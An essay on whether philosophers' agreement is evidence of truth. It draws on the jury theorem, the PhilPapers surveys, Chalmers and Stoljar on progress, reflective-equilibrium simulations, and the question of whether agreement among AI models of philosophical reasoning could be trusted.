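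If each philosopher's chance p of being right is below 1/2, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. At p = 0.4, the majority of 101 philosophers is right only about 2% of the time. Strong agreement therefore supports an answer only if we already have some reason to think that philosophers do better than chance on that kind of question.

The theorem also depends on the philosophers' judgments being independent. Suppose their shared training helps them on 80% of questions, where each has a 70% chance of being right, and misleads them on the other 20%, where each has only a 20% chance. Each philosopher is right 60% of the time overall. The majority of a large group is right on nearly all of the first kind of question and almost none of the second, so its accuracy levels off at about 80% however many philosophers join. If they all copied the same teacher, the majority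 would be right only as often as the teacher.

According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), scepticism persists about using expert testimony to settle philosophical questions, even though philosophers divide their work into small technical problems as if they relied on each other's findings. People who refuse to defer to colleagues are less likely to copy their mistakes, so their agreement may be better evidence of convergence. But they may still have read the same books and learned from the same teachers which intuitions to take seriously.

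### What philosophers believe

The best evidence about how much philosophers agree comes from the PhilPapers Surveys. In 2009, 931 philosophers from 99 departments answered 30 questions. The 2020 survey repeated these questions, added 70 more, and covered a much larger population. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table shows their answers to some central questions and how the answers changed among people who took both surveys.

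| Question | All respondents, 2020 | Same people, 2009 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a god? | No 67%, yes 19% | No: 79% to 77% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism 59%; yes, but it is not compatible 19%; no 11% | Compatible: 61% to 62% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | Yes: 61% to 59% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% | Yes: 55% to 56% |
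| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No 42%, yes 38% | No: 40% to 34% |
| What should we do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes 39%, take one 31% | Both: 35% to 34% |
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | Consequentialism: 29% to 24% |

(The last column counts skipped questions and combined answers as "other", so its figures aren't comparable with those in the middle column.)

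When philosophers disagree, we can work out a minimum share who lack the right answer, even if nobody knows which answer is right. If either "yes" or "no" is the right answer about abstract objects, then at least 58% of these philosophers don't hold it. Agreement gives no maximum for that share, because everybody could be wrong.

Taking the jury theorem literally would give absurd results. On abstract objects, 686 philosophers chose "no" and 629 chose "yes". If each independently had a 60% chance of being right, the lead of 57 would multiply the odds in favour of "no" by 1.5^57, or about ten billion, even though the split is nearly even. The 60% assumption also conflicts with the data, since about 789 of these 1,315 philosophers should then have chosen the right answer, and neither side came close. The split fits equally well with each philosopher having a 52% chance of being right, which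 would favour "no", or a 48% chance, which would favour "yes".

### Do their views move towards agreement?

Convergence is a change over time, and the surveys found little change. Among philosophers who answered both times, support for most views, measured relative to rival views, rose or fell by less than two percentage points. The largest shift was on whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. Support for diverting it fell from 75% to 67%, and support for leaving it alone rose from 6% to 11%.

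Comparable departments didn't consistently move towards majority views either. Compatibilism about free will, already the most popular view, gained support, but so did not diverting the trolley, which few philosophers favour. The most popular view of aesthetic value changed from objective to subjective. Some changes in departments came from turnover, since the views that gained more in departments than among individuals also tended to be more popular with younger philosophers. A profession can therefore move towards agreement without anyone changing their mind, if the people who join it already agree.

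Some of the largest differences between specialists and other philosophers may also be due to who joins a field. Among philosophers who chose either theism or atheism, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of others. Studying the arguments may lead people to theism, or theists may be more likely to study the philosophy of religion. The surveys can't separate these explanations, which have opposite implications for whether we should defer to the specialists.

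The 2020 survey also shows how a shared influence can shift many answers at once. Philosophers answered the trolley question and a similar one about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people. Of those who took a side on the trolley question, 89% would divert the trolley if they saw that question first, but only 78% if they saw the footbridge question first. Those who saw the footbridge question first and refused to push were more likely to leave the trolley alone. Such strong effects may be unusual, since nine other pairs of related questions showed no clear effect of order. But if a lecturer always taught the footbridge case first, the resulting agreement among students would partly reflect the order of teaching.

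Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and the people who responded to the surveys may differ from those who didn't. The surveys also leave out philosophers at non-English-speaking institutions who don't publish in English, and most of the questions come from one tradition. A broader sample might well show more disagreement.

### Why hasn't philosophy converged more?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) considers a longer period. He accepts that philosophy makes progress and asks why it doesn't make more. His central thesis is that "there has not been large collective convergence to the truth" on philosophy's big questions, such as how mind and body are related or whether there is a god. He defines *convergence* as an increase in agreement over some period, on questions that people considered big at the start of that period. Convergence is *large* if it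 is as great as in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period.

Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that there has not been large convergence on philosophy's big questions. The second is that if so, there has not been large convergence to the truth on them either. The second premise could be false, because "large" means large compared with science, and scientists could have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers converged weakly on truths. Chalmers thinks the premise holds as long as agreement in science is at least as likely to be agreement on the truth as agreement in philosophy is.

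Chalmers supports the first premise with the 2009 survey, in which only one of thirty questions had an answer with more than 80% support: that an external world exists and that we can know about it. On 23 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60%. He also compares the 23 open problems in mathematics that David Hilbert set out in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

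The lists aren't perfectly comparable, because Hilbert was choosing problems for mathematicians to work on, whereas Russell was introducing readers to questions that philosophers had already failed to settle for centuries. Chalmers recognises that the ideal evidence would be surveys from 1809 and 1909, in philosophy and in each of the sciences, and predicts that they would support him. But he also suggests that, on optimistic assumptions, 10–20% more philosophers might have held true views in 2009 about the big questions of 1809 than did in 1809.

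Philosophers seem better at agreeing on what is false. Chalmers's example is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, as Gettier's counterexamples are supposed to have shown. But agreement on this is weaker than he suggests. In 2020, 24% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a survey question on the analysis of knowledge still accepted or leaned towards the justified true belief analysis.

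Chalmers's explanation is that philosophical arguments rarely compel agreement. A mathematical proof starts from axioms that nearly all mathematicians accept, and experiments give scientists observations that are very hard to deny. Philosophers' arguments for substantial conclusions almost always include a premise that an opponent can easily reject. Two philosophers can then respond to the same conflict by giving up different claims, as Giovanni and Peter Singer do over drowning children and expensive suits. Both may learn something, but they still disagree. A utilitarian who faces a counterexample can adopt a more complicated utilitarianism, just as a theist can respond to the existence of evil by giving up the claim that God is all-powerful. In such cases, the argument rules out a particular version of a view but not the general view.

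New methods have not changed this. Chalmers lists several from the last century or so, including formal models and experiments on people's intuitions, and finds that each led to new insights without settling any big question. Connecting a formal or experimental result to a philosophical conclusion usually requires a further premise, which is often as controversial as the conclusion.

Disagreement among philosophers doesn't prevent individuals from finding the truth. Chalmers says that on his more optimistic days he can convince himself that he has converged on it over time. He thinks a good argument can give one person knowledge even when others reject it, but a community cannot collectively know an answer about which its experts seriously disagree. He also doubts physicalism, the majority view on the mind. *The P Word*, in Philosophy Now, agrees with him and says physicalism is probably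 wrong. If so, a consensus on it would not be convergence to the truth.

### The case for optimism

In *Philosophical progress*, Stoljar (2017) defends what he calls a reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have correctly answered philosophical questions in the past and can expect to do so again. Part of his argument is that a topic can outlast the questions people once asked about it. Philosophers may have answered earlier questions about mind and body and moved on to new ones, so their continuing arguments about the topic don't show that they have made no progress since Descartes.

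Descartes, for example, held that no machine could arrange words so as to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, and he used this to tell machines from humans. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, observe that large language models appear to do what he thought inconceivable. Whether a machine could talk was once a philosophical question about mind and matter, and it now has an answer. Philosophers now ask instead whether a machine that talks understands anything or has experiences.

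Chalmers accepts that philosophers have settled some past questions and that others passed to new sciences such as psychology. But he argues that these were a small fraction of the big questions of 1809 or 1909, smaller than the fraction settled in the natural sciences. This is compatible with Stoljar's optimism, because Stoljar asks whether there is progress and Chalmers asks how much. Most philosophers seem to accept that there is some. In the 2020 survey, 42% thought philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% a little, and 4% none.

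The amount of progress in philosophy, like a finite-error guarantee, depends on how we count questions. If we count "What is the relation between mind and body?" as one question, it remains open after centuries, but if each claim Descartes made about the mind raises a separate question, philosophers have probably settled many of them.

Chalmers's thesis is also no evidence against a limit guarantee, because such a guarantee allows any amount of delay. It is evidence against the stronger claim that philosophers already use a method that quickly leads most of them to the truth, since they would then mostly agree.

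### Simulating reflective equilibrium

We can rerun a computer model from different starting points to see whether they lead to the same views, which we can't do with the history of philosophy. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a model of reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together.

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic and the valid arguments that connect them. A simulated person has *commitments*, which are the sentences they currently accept, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The combination scores higher when the theory's implications match the commitments better, when the theory implies more with fewer principles, and when more of the person's original commitments survive. The person first adopts the theory that gives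 the best score with their current commitments, then the commitments that give the best score with that theory, and so on until neither changes. The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

In a simple example, a person begins with three judgements:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
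- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five people.

The pool also contains the principle that people must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for fit, 0.35 for the economy of the theory and 0.10 for keeping the original commitments, the person adopts the principle and decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. The person's judgements now all fit the principle, but the person has given up one that 63% of philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted.

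Later simulations with these weights tested whether different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each built from seven sentences and their negations and paired with two random sets of starting commitments. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, meaning a combination of theory and commitments that has the highest possible score and in which the theory implies exactly those commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (about 27%) it was the same one.

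Reflection did make views more compatible. Among the pairs that could be compared, the two people's starting commitments were consistent with each other in 7% of cases, and their final commitments in 31%. But 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

A second round of simulations took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they ended in only about 22 different sets of commitments. This didn't settle any individual question, because for every set of arguments, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another.

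The model contains no facts about which sentences are true, so these results concern only agreement. Much of the agreement seems to come from a preference, shared by everyone in the simulations, for theories that imply a lot with few principles, because final views became more compatible as this preference got stronger. If particularists are right that no set of principles determines which acts are right, a shared preference for simple principles would lead people to agree on something false.

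Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed a model in which people consider one new case at a time instead of having all the cases from the start. Someone whose principle conflicts with an intuition can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how strictly cases must fit it. Each choice affects how they deal with later cases. In the simulations, people who started with the same principles and shared the same intuitions could still diverge because they made different choices.

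The two models simplify philosophy in different ways, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against comparing them directly. Neither model lets people discuss their views in detail, as real philosophers constantly do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think interaction between members probably helps real communities reach a shared equilibrium. Discussion can spread good arguments, but it also makes philosophers' conclusions less independent. If philosophers agree mainly because they talk to each other, the jury theorem gives us little reason to trust their conclusions.

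### Would agreement between models be a better test?

In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a reader doubts that we could ever know we had solved metaphilosophy, and suggests looking for agreement among models instead. Researchers would build a variety of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning, then compare them with each other and with examples of human reasoning not used to build them. If improved models kept agreeing, people could start to trust them and take actions that most of the models approved. Each model would only have to rate the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous, even if the answers differed. The reader is optimistic that this would work fairly early on, but calls the optimism poorly justified and possibly the result of motivated reasoning.

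Dai replies that it would be easy to miss an error that nobody knew to test for. The models might fail on classes of philosophical problems that people haven't yet realised exist. He considers the proposal much riskier than trying to understand what people do when they do philosophy, or than giving excellent researchers a safe place to think without time pressure.

The history of the theory of knowledge illustrates his worry. Suppose that in 1950 somebody had built two models of how to judge whether a person knows something, one based on justified true belief and the other on a better theory. Tests with ordinary cases would have found almost no disagreement. The models would disagree on cases like Gettier's, in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, but few philosophers would have thought to include such a case before 1963. If two models agree on 1,000 randomly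 chosen test questions, we can be fairly confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of questions of the same kinds, but we can't infer anything about how often they disagree on other kinds.

Even on familiar questions, more frequent agreement can be weaker evidence that the shared answer is right. Suppose two models each give the wrong answer to 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, but their shared answer is right only 80% of the time. Successive models built by the same people from the same texts are likely to share many errors, so continued agreement between them might only show that each has inherited the errors of the one before.

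Comparing the models with human reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because people may have the same blind spots. Disagreement is more useful, since two models that give opposite answers can't both be right, and researchers can then look for the argument or assumption behind the difference. Building models in very different ways would make such disagreements more likely and any remaining agreement more informative.

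Existing language models aren't independent of philosophers or of each other, because they learn from much of the same writing. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera told a model to impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science, using information about each person's background and beliefs. They compared the model's answers with the participants' own on 30 statements about whether science describes the world as it really is. On average, the answers differed by only a few percent, and the model's were more coherent. The researchers wanted to see whether a model could reproduce the views of a human population, and it could do this well whether or not those views were true.
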